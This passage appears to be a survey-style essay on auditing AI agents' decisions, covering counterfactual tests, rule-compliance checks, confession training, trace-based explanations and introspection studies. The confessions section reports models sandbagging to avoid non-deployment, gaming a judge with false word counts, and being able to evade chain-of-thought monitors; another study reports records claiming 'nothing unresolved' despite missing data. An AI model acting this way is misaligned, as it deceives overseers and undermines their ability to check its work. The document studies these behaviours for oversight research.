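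Finding the smallest change requires knowing the model's *decision boundary*, which separates the inputs that lead to one prediction from those that lead to the other. To map it, the researchers designed three tasks small enough to list every possible case, and had each model make a prediction for all of them. They could then measure how far each reply went beyond the smallest change that would have worked:

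$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the model's reply, and $z^*$ is the nearest case where the model predicts the opposite. The distance $d$ averages the changes across all features, each as a fraction of that feature's range. Suppose blood pressure is the only feature, it ranges from 80 to 180, and the original value is 135. A reply of 80 is 0.55 away and the boundary at 110 is 0.25 away, so the excess distance is 0.30.

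The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. First they asked for any change that would reverse the prediction. In a separate run they asked for the smallest one and explained how they would measure it. The table gives the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| What the model predicts | Facts it receives | Possible cases | Average excess distance when any change would do | Found a smallest change when asked for it |
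|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Age, education | 1,920 | 0.16 | 26.2% |
| House price above $1.5 million | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 | 0.42 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 | 0.50 | 17.5% |

When any change was allowed, o3's replies were valid 100% of the time, but they changed far more than necessary. Asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 described the largest possible house (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that large houses cost more could give that reply for almost any model, so it is not evidence of self-knowledge.

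When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid replies fell from 97.1% to 36.3%, and o3's share fell to around 40%. Across all models and tasks, the models found a smallest change only 14.9% of the time, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any task.

A model could succeed at this task either by using information about where its boundary is or by considering possible changes and predicting its own response to each. Mayne and colleagues checked several other possible causes of poor results. One was that a model's predictions might vary from run to run, leaving it without a stable boundary. But when they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid replies remained invalid under every wording. Another was that some models might be unable to calculate the distances.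 The weaker ones struggled with this, but o3 identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. Results were similar when the researchers tried 20 versions of the request and three other measures of distance with Llama 3.3 70B.

Self-prediction seems to be missing. The researchers read 30 samples of reasoning by the larger of the two DeepSeek models and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own response. It often wrote as though the boundary belonged to some other model. When the researchers then told it to consider candidate changes and predict its own decision for each, the share of valid replies on the house task rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

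This is more troubling for auditors than the omitted hints because the researchers asked directly, the models had access to every relevant feature, and none of the features was odd or embarrassing to mention. It is also compatible with the accurate weight reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments. A model may accurately report that area affects its predictions more than bathrooms do, yet be unable to report correctly how large a house must be before it predicts a price above $1.5 million.

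The models in the study may still have known roughly where their boundaries were. A model that aimed for the boundary with a slightly wrong idea of its position would miss about half the time, and o3's 40% is not far below that. Llama 3.3 70B's replies on the house task were valid only 15.2% of the time, which looks more like a consistent tendency to change too little. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how far the invalid replies fell short. They also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

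Mayne thinks training is partly to blame, because it rewards models for predicting the outside world but not for predicting themselves. He is less sure that this holds for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model may plan better if it can predict what it is able to do. Many current agents receive such training, so they may predict themselves better than the models in this study. But predicting which problems a model can solve is different from predicting the price at which it would switch suppliers.

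### Agents that make decisions together

An auditor may want to know how much two agents making a joint decision took each other into account. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared agents with 764 people who had played the same foraging game. Players choose among nine numbered locations. The reward is the square of the location's number, but higher-numbered locations also carry a greater risk of a predator attack. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each agent predicted its partner's choice and then made its own, and the pair foraged at the midpoint of their choices. Afterwards, each agent stated its share of the credit for a harvest or the blame for an attack.

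All 800 agents used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers estimated how much each agent compromised by fitting its choices to a formula. For agents that moved towards their partners, the value of location $x$ was

$$L(x) = w\,O(x) + (1 - w)\,Q(x)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the agent's own preference for the location, $O(x)$ is highest where the agent expects its partner to go, and $w$ is the weight it gives its partner. The average weight was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people.

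Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, although the bias was smaller in agents. People who gave their partners more weight were less biased, with a correlation of −0.25, compared with −0.15 in agents. After the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices, the correlation was −0.13 in people and −0.04 in agents, and the agents' figure was indistinguishable from zero. Okada and colleagues describe the agents' attributions as "largely decoupled" from compromise and warn against relying on self-reports for oversight.

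That warning goes further than the experiment can support. The agents only divided credit and blame without explaining their choices, and an agent could divide them fairly without revealing how much it had considered its partner. Even in people, a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The agents also gave the middle answer in 74% of rounds, which left little variation in which to detect a correlation. Their attributions did reflect what happened in the game, because they took more responsibility after making the riskier choice, much as people did. The experiment does show that an agent's judgements about a shared outcome can seem reasonable even when an auditor can learn little from them about how it chose.

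In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude and Mistral agents played a game in which they could cooperate or defect, and selected a reason when they apologised. Pairs in which agents said they wanted to repair trust went on to behave very differently from one another, even after identical earlier moves. This is also only weak evidence that the reasons were false, because what a pair does next depends on both agents.

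### Useful accounts that may still be rationalisations

Models' explanations do contain useful information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. The explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best-performing models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

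But an explanation can help with prediction without identifying the cause. Wang (2026) argues this in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, though about language models' accounts of human decisions, not their own. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, producing a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A system can predict choices from correlations and then attach a sensible reason to each prediction. Even if those reasons help someone else predict the choices, they may not be the real ones. Similarly, if the cheapest offer is always listed first, "I pick the cheapest" predicts every purchase by an agent that simply takes the first offer.

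Wang proposes that an account should count as an explanation only if it meets four requirements. It must specify what it explains, such as a preference, a rule or the influence of context. The evidence must distinguish it from weaker alternatives, including reasons that a system merely invents once it knows the choice. The test must suit the claim. If a model's account is that people rejected a gamble because they are especially sensitive to losses, researchers could present the same outcomes as gains and see whether the choices change as the account predicts. Finally, the conclusion must not extend beyond the tasks and people in the study.

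These requirements are easier to meet with an agent than with a person, because an agent won't remember earlier runs of a counterfactual test. The auditor can also adapt Wang's suggested test, in which researchers swap the outcome a model has to explain. If the agent bought the $31 box, she could edit the transcript to show that it bought the $39 box, then ask the agent why it chose that one. If the agent fluently defended the $39 box, she would know that it can produce reasons for purchases it never made, so fluency should not count in favour of its account of the $31 box.

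Wang's standard would still count a reconstruction as an explanation if it passed the tests. An agent could correctly infer from its past purchases that it prefers low prices, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers were right about the ratings of intelligence. But besides the causes the agent names, the auditor has to test some that she chooses herself, including ones that would be poor reasons for buying anything.

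## The view that rules should be fixed in advance and compliance checked

Supporters of the third view want to write an agent's rules before it starts work, so that an auditor can check whether each decision follows from the rules and the inputs. If she asks "Why did you buy that box?", the agent might give any number of reasons, such as the price, the delivery date, the brand or the manager's past orders, and she would need a separate test for each. "Did you buy the cheapest offer that arrives by Wednesday?" is a yes-or-no question, and she can work out the right answer from the transaction log without asking the agent.

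Models answer open questions about their own behaviour poorly, which supports this view. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' direct self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. A model can also follow a rule that it can't state. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes training a model to avoid five banned ingredients. After fine-tuning on 900 dishes, the model complied about 90% of the time, but when the researchers asked it to list the banned ingredients, it named an average of 0.16 out of five. Adding 20 examples of correct lists to the training data did not raise that score. An auditor who asked this model for its rules would conclude that it had almost none, but could find that it usually obeyed them by checking its dishes for the five ingredients.

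### Checking a trace against written rules

An agent's *trace* is the record of its tool calls and their results. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about traces in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. One of their examples is

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point in the trace" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at that point or later". The formula requires the agent to cite something at some point after every search. A program can evaluate it on any trace and will always get the same result, which is not true of a language model that judges the trace.

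Each rule $i$ also has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent obeyed:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{violated}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Suppose the purchasing agent must compare all four offers (weight 3), open the delivery page before it orders (weight 2) and get approval for anything above $50 (weight 5). If it skips only the delivery page, it scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the score, so an auditor also needs the list of broken rules.

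Rules fixed in advance can distinguish runs that produce the same result. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of an agent that answers a question about a code repository. In one run it searches the repository and reads the relevant file. In another it gives the same correct answer from memory, a method that will fail without warning once someone changes the code. The first run passes a rule that every name in the answer must have appeared in a tool result, and the second fails it.

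The same program can check a proposed tool call before the agent makes it. It can't check every rule this way, because an agent that has searched but not yet cited anything may still cite something later. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on 12 kinds of artificial workflow. Blocking calls that broke a rule and warning the agent improved compliance in five of the models. All seven had the most trouble with rules about the overall order of calls.

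Other rules need interpretation. No simple program can decide whether a customer-service agent has made a "subjective comment", for example. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether the agent obeyed them. In one test case, a customer with seven flight reservations asked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it a perfect score because the database ended in the correct state.

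AgentPex gave the same trace 85 out of 100. The agent's instructions prohibited writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and it had done so four times. It had also remarked that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", which AgentPex counted as a subjective comment. AgentPex also faulted the agent for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That criticism has a weaker basis than the others. Checking again may be good practice, but the step comes from a plan that AgentPex's own model predicted for the task, and the agent was never given that plan to follow.

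### A poker agent that breaks the rule it has just written

These rules mostly concern the steps an agent takes. An auditor may also want to know whether a decision follows from the numbers and the rule the agent says it is using. Yufeng Wang's preprint *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studies this in Texas Hold'em poker.

The study relies on two poker terms. A hand's *equity* is the share of the pot it would win on average if the players saw the remaining cards without any more betting. The *pot odds* are the price of staying in the hand as a fraction of the pot after the player has paid:

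$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{amount to call}}{\text{pot} + \text{amount to call}}$$

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. A player with an equity of 0.42 would get back 0.42 × 60 = 25.2 chips on average for those 10, so calling is better than folding. In general, calling beats folding when equity is higher than the pot odds, if we ignore later betting.

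In the main diagnostic run, Claude Haiku 4.5 played all four seats for 150 hands. For each decision, it wrote its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines, then the action in a format the simulator could execute. The prompt supplied the rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The study therefore tests whether an agent applies a rule it has been given, not whether it can report a rule of its own.

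In one logged hand, the agent estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, then restated the rule. The threshold for a raise was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so the rule required a raise. The agent instead wrote "call" on the decision line, explaining that its hand had only marginal strength against several opponents. An auditor doesn't need to understand poker or how the model works to see that this decision breaks the rule.

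Wang also checked whether agents carried out the decisions they stated. For Haiku, the stated decision and the action disagreed in only 0.7% of cases when a program read the decision from its labelled line. When a program inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent disagreement rose to 26.4%, and the program could extract a decision from only about half of the responses. It would often pick the wrong option from a sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A study that infers decisions from free text could therefore report a large gap between words and actions that is mostly due to errors in extracting the decisions.

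The 0.7% figure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning caused the action, because the agent writes its decision immediately before acting and only has to repeat it. The agent was less reliable at the harder step of getting from the numbers and the rule to the decision. Among the 1,928 decisions in which all the labelled lines were readable, Wang counted 218 misapplications of the stated rule, or 11.3%.

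That count may be too low. Wang compared every decision with the action that a similar rule recommended, using equity the simulator had calculated by dealing out the remaining cards 500 times. The 218 cases come only from decisions that differed from this recommendation, so they exclude any in which the agent broke its stated rule but happened to match the recommended action.

Separating the steps also helps identify what to fix. In a similar run, DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied rules in only 3.1% of readable decisions. About half of its errors came from poor estimates of equity, so a calculator might help it more than a stricter instruction to follow the rule.

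### What one-sided breaches suggest

In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the agent erred towards caution by calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. The decisions were rarely close, and the agent's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for a raise. Wang concludes that the model followed phrases such as "marginal strength" instead of the calculation.

If so, the agent was following a second principle that it left out of its rule line, perhaps "don't raise with a hand that looks weak". Random arithmetic mistakes would not usually produce large errors in one direction. Auditors can discover an agent's unstated principles by collecting the cases where it broke a clear rule and looking for what they have in common.

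The 99.5% figure doesn't by itself show that the agent prefers caution, though, because a raise is the boldest action available and any departure from a required raise is cautious. Suppose the rule required a raise in 90 of 100 decisions and the agent broke the rule at random a tenth of the time. On average, nine of its ten breaches would involve a required raise and so would look cautious. To rule out this explanation, an auditor should compare how often the agent fails to raise when it should with how often it stays in when it should fold.

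A further experiment gives better evidence that hedging contributed to the errors. Wang told half of the agents at a table to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, and to raise whenever the rule required it. They misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for agents with the original prompt. But because the new prompt added both instructions at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered. An auditor could test the suspected principle more directly by supplying a fixed equity of 0.42 and changing only the number of opponents.

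Following the rule more closely also doesn't necessarily mean playing better. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, so the rule, taken literally, requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, which few good players would do. Wang describes the recommended actions as a simplified reference, not as perfect play. The mechanical instruction raised agreement with those actions from 60.6% to 68.8%, but this does not show that the agents won more chips. In the logged hand, calling might have been the better choice.

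An auditor must also check an agent against the rule it received. In another comparison, Wang gave some agents a prompt that told them to fold when equity was below the pot odds and to "call or raise" when it was above. Haiku agents with this prompt matched the recommended action in 54.6% of decisions, compared with 61.0% for agents told to think step by step. Wang concludes that putting a rule in the prompt does not reliably improve compliance with it. But the recommendation required a raise in many cases where this prompt allowed a call, so an agent could obey its prompt perfectly and still get a low score.

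### Confessions

Writing every rule as a formula takes a lot of work, and many instructions are vague. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to do much of the checking itself. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied and assesses, with evidence, whether the answer satisfied each one. It also lists any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

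During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way as a proof of concept. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

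OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reports an average "false negative" rate of 4.4%. This is the share of all cases in which the model misbehaved and did not confess. It is not the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed, which depends on how often the model misbehaved:

$$P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{misbehaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{misbehaviour and no confession})}{P(\text{misbehaviour})}$$

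A rate of 4.4% would mean that the model failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

A model could also learn to deceive the judge model that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. If a false confession would fool the judge half of the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time. A model that cheated on a programming test can point to the line of code where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify.

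An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. It used the same judge, which was bad at counting words, to reward both a model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to trick the judge with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. However, a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points it out, so the task favors the argument. If a breach is hard to detect, the judge might accept a false claim of compliance 95% of the time. Honesty would then earn more reward only if the judge accepted honest confessions even more often.

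OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but less so for an audit of decision principles, because an agent that doesn't recognise its preference for the top of the list can't report it.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say so and to name the instruction it had broken. Before training, it more often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Some models respond by deliberately giving wrong answers, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In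 most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues describe these cases as borderline. For a principle audit, the cases are clear failures because the model reported what it had done but not why. An auditor who knew only that the answers were wrong might train the model further in the subject, even though it could already answer correctly.

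Another way to catch misbehaviour is *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a second model reads the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the chain of thought, the confession or both. On many test sets, a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the chain of thought, though confessions helped on some. They note that many of these sets test whether a hint or bias influenced the answer, whereas confessions focus on broken instructions. But an auditor who suspects a position bias is looking for this kind of influence.

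Confessions have an advantage when the written reasoning is missing or unreliable. OpenAI reports that they still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. This advantage may become more important because OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) acknowledges, based mainly on tests that instruct the models to evade chain-of-thought monitors, that its latest models could do so under adversarial conditions.

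Training a model to confess honestly changes the same model that does the work, so it could in theory affect the main answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the researchers switch off while the model is working. An auditor can switch the adapter on afterwards to ask what happened.

### Compliance records from an untrained model

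An auditor without access to a model's training might ask it to fill in a form. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, using 100 synthetic logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent ran a query and then a broader one, which the tool accepted but never returned a result for. A user then asked a question that only the broader query could settle. The model had to answer the user and attach a structured record of its findings, with a section for anything unresolved.

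The model noted the missing result in only 29 of the 100 records. In the other 71, it wrote that nothing remained open. With a shorter form that asked only for findings, it noted the missing result in 5 of 100. A second run gave similar numbers, and this time Rocchia also compared each record with the written answer beside it. The 30 records that noted the gap all accompanied answers that mentioned it, and the other 70 records and their answers all omitted it. The form therefore revealed nothing that a careful reader of the answers would have missed.

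The simpler instruction "Be honest in your response" changed the answers more than the form with an unresolved section did. With nothing added to the prompt, 73 of 100 answers did not mention the missing result. The instruction reduced this to 9, while the form left it at 70. Most answers given with the instruction still used the old data, but with a caveat.

When Rocchia asked the model specifically whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in that check. This supports asking closed questions, but all of those logs did have missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have done equally well. Asking the same question about logs in which every query returned would help test for this.

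The study covers one model and one scenario, and Rocchia developed the tool that the form comes from. Still, it shows why an auditor shouldn't accept "nothing unresolved" as proof of compliance. She can check this claim with a program that searches the trace for calls without results.

### Explanations built from execution traces

Traces can also be the basis for a full explanation of an agent's work. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, first divide the user's goal into requirements. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled and what evidence the trace contains for each. It must point to the exact part of the trace that supports each proposal. Ordinary code then discards proposals with invalid references and labels any mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence.

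The agent's next action shows whether it treats a requirement as settled. In the invented purchase, one requirement might be that the paper arrives by Wednesday. The labels in the table come from Vineis and colleagues, and the cases are invented:

| What happens in the trace | Label for the delivery requirement |
|---|---|
| The delivery page promises Tuesday, and the agent orders | Externally grounded |
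| The agent orders without any information about delivery | Ungrounded |
| The delivery page promises Tuesday, but the agent keeps looking for a delivery date | Missed external evidence |
| The agent has found no delivery date and keeps looking | Genuine gap |
| The agent notes that this supplier always delivers the next day, and orders | Self grounded |

Vineis and colleagues treat this purchase as consistent with the evidence because they count the agent's own notes as internal evidence. But the agent may have invented the claim about the supplier, so an auditor who wants independent support should accept only evidence from outside the agent.

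Once it has the labels, a language model turns the structured report into a readable explanation, and it may use only what the report contains. Vineis and colleagues produced explanations for 548 traces of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of these traces, human annotators built reference reports directly from the logs. The method's reports recovered an average of 81.6% of the requirement entries in the references. When the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the whole report at once, the average was 6.1%.

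The scoring accounts for part of that gap. An entry counted as wrong if any detail differed from the reference, including which piece of evidence it cited, and 74% of the reports from direct prompting scored zero. A larger model might also do better without the extra steps. But the full method also did better when people rated the final explanations. They judged all 32 of its explanations to be at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with 48% of the 23 explanations that the model wrote directly from the log.

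"Faithful to the trace" is a weaker standard than faithful to the cause of a decision. If the purchasing agent buys the cheapest box because it is first in the list, an explanation can correctly describe the list, the price and the order, with a reference for each, and never mention that position affected the choice. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only behaviour and evidence that the trace records. Even a complete trace doesn't record what the agent would have done with a different list.

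### Principles that nobody listed

A compliance check can find breaches of the rules on its list, but it can miss a principle that nobody thought to include. Suppose the company's policy allows any offer below $45 with a rating of at least 4 and delivery within a week. All four offers in the earlier table of prices and ratings qualify. An agent that always takes the first offer will comply every time, and the company will keep paying $36 for paper it could buy for $31.

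Under a policy of "buy the cheapest", the same purchase is a breach. A stricter rule can therefore let the check reveal more. Wang could see the poker agent's caution because the rule allowed only one action for each pair of numbers, and would have missed it if the rule had allowed either a call or a raise.

Strict rules can even help uncover a principle they don't include, if the auditor studies the breaches as well as counting them. In the invented test of list order described earlier, the agent broke the rule "buy the cheapest" in a quarter of its runs, and sorting those breaches by list position would reveal its bias.

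But a manager can't make every rule strict, because she uses an agent partly to make choices she hasn't specified. Extracting rules automatically doesn't solve this. Sharma and colleagues instruct AgentPex to extract only policy rules that the source material states explicitly, so that it doesn't invent requirements. If a company's instructions never mention list position, AgentPex won't add a rule about it. Confessions cover implicit instructions too, but Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer its developers' questions honestly and still not reveal problems they didn't know to ask about.

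An auditor who suspects a position bias can write a rule requiring the agent to choose the same offer when the order of the list changes. No single trace can show whether the agent obeys this rule, so checking compliance requires a counterfactual test.

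## Whether a model knows more about its decisions than an outside reader

The counterfactual tests, regressions and compliance checks described so far all examine the agent from outside, using records of its decisions. An auditor could give the same records to a second model and ask it to explain the purchases. The agent's own explanation deserves more weight than the second model's only if it draws on information missing from those records.

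Researchers say a model has *privileged access* when it has information about its own workings that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. A self-report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than the observer's report. Nisbett and Wilson applied this standard to people, and participants in the study by Morris and colleagues met it when they described their choices of homes and films.

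Whether an agent knows more about its decisions than an outside reader affects who should audit the principles behind them. If it doesn't, a manager loses nothing by giving the audit to another model, which may not share the agent's blind spots. If it does, an outside audit could miss evidence that only the agent can supply.

### A second model as the observer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised what has become the standard test. They recorded how model A behaved, trained both A and a different model B on those records, and had both predict A's behaviour on new tasks. B plays the outside observer. The result is A's lead over B:

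$$\text{self-advantage} = \text{accuracy}(A \text{ predicts } A) - \text{accuracy}(B \text{ predicts } A)$$

If A has nothing to go on except the records, it should have no consistent lead.

The questions were about A's short answers to hypothetical prompts. Suppose A would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers would ask for the second letter of its continuation, and the right answer would be "u". They asked for a property of the continuation because A could otherwise succeed by just continuing the phrase. The models had to reply without written reasoning. The researchers trained them on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six others.

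Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score on Llama either, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

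The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

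Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use *self-simulation*, which means working out internally what they would answer and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't work out a whole review before it produces the first word.

Self-simulation is of limited use to an auditor, because it reveals what the agent would do, and she can find that out by running the agent. To learn why it chose the $31 box, the agent would have to simulate its choice from two versions of the list and compare the results. One of the study's further tests comes close to this. In it, models predicted whether a hint, or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?", would sway Llama's answer. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Both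 did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also points out that two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, and these differences could give a model an advantage in predicting itself without any introspection. Llama already has its own habits, whereas GPT-4o has to learn them from examples. A model closely related to Llama might predict Llama's behavior as well as Llama does, so a fair test also needs an outside model that resembles the target.

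### Three kinds of explanation

Belinda Li and colleagues report a self-advantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to predict the results of three procedures that researchers use to study a target model:

- **Feature description.** The explainer receives a pattern of activity from inside the target and says what kind of text produces it. If the pattern appears on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
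- **Activation patching.** While the target processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** The researchers remove a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The explainer predicts whether the target's answer changes, and to what.

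After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time for patching and 83.4% for ablation. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data to predict Qwen, scored 54.1% and 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9%, so even a model that could learn to predict itself well would do so poorly off the shelf.

The results for feature descriptions suggest that it matters more for the explainer to resemble the target model than to be the same model. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, its own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and very similar training, scored 77.0. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its own descriptions scored 43.5, while those from a version of it with extra training to follow instructions scored 57.1. Li and colleagues argue that an explainer does better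 when its internal activity resembles the target's. That makes sense, because the explainer receives a piece of that activity as input and may be unable to interpret it if the format is different from its own. In an audit, a closely related model might therefore do this job as well as the agent itself.

A foreign format can't explain the ablation result, because the explainer receives only text in that test. Self-simulation might explain it. Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint by answering the question, while Llama has to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong. This also helps Qwen predict whether the hint changes its answer at all, since a hint makes no difference if it points to the answer Qwen would have given anyway. When scored only on predicting whether the answer changes, Qwen got 87.0 and Llama got 70.5.

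### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change after it has learned to describe itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied whether its explanations then change too. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt. All the training examples described how the original Qwen behaved, but the training slightly changed the model's behaviour.

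Suppose the original model answers A when the prompt contains the hint "A", and B when it doesn't. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B in both cases, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that had only memorised the explanations in its training data would still describe the old behaviour.

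When the old and new explanations disagreed, the trained model usually described its current behaviour, doing so 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. *Strangers to Themselves* raises a concern to which this result is relevant, that such training teaches a model only about how it behaved before.

The effect depended on a penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour. Without it, the model drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong. The model's explanations tracked its current behaviour when at least 70% of the examples agreed with that behaviour, but failed to at 60% or below. When they varied the speed of training, they found evidence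 that agreement is not the only factor, so the conditions for the effect remain unclear.

The control was an unusually good outsider, a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B trained on the first copy's behaviour and explanations. It explained the first copy's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the first copy itself. The two copies had the same architecture and early training, so this gap is hard to attribute to a general difference between model families. The second copy also explained its own behaviour better than it explained the first copy's behaviour, which it had trained on.

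The model could also explain behaviour it had never learned to explain. It learned answers to nonsense questions alongside its ordinary training in explanation. It then predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions with 90.5% accuracy, while a model that hadn't learned the answers explained this behaviour no better than chance.

This is probably because the model uses some of the same internal activity to answer and to explain. When the researchers moved pieces of activity from one prompt to another, changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

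This is the best evidence here that a self-report can draw on the process that produces the decision. But each model was trained on one task with one kind of cue, and the question always named the cue. A purchasing agent trained this way might correctly predict what it would buy if the supplier removed a best-seller label, and keep doing so after an update. It might not mention the label, though, if the manager asked why it had bought the box.

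### Investigating unexpected behaviour with CHIVE

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew which input to vary. An auditor often doesn't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and then investigates its causes. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times, so that the researchers can measure how often a behaviour occurs.
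2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. CHIVE keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of the answers. For each one, the screening model writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer. The wording of this question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An agent proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 counterfactual tests. In each, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of answers and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. Another model applies the fixed question to every answer.
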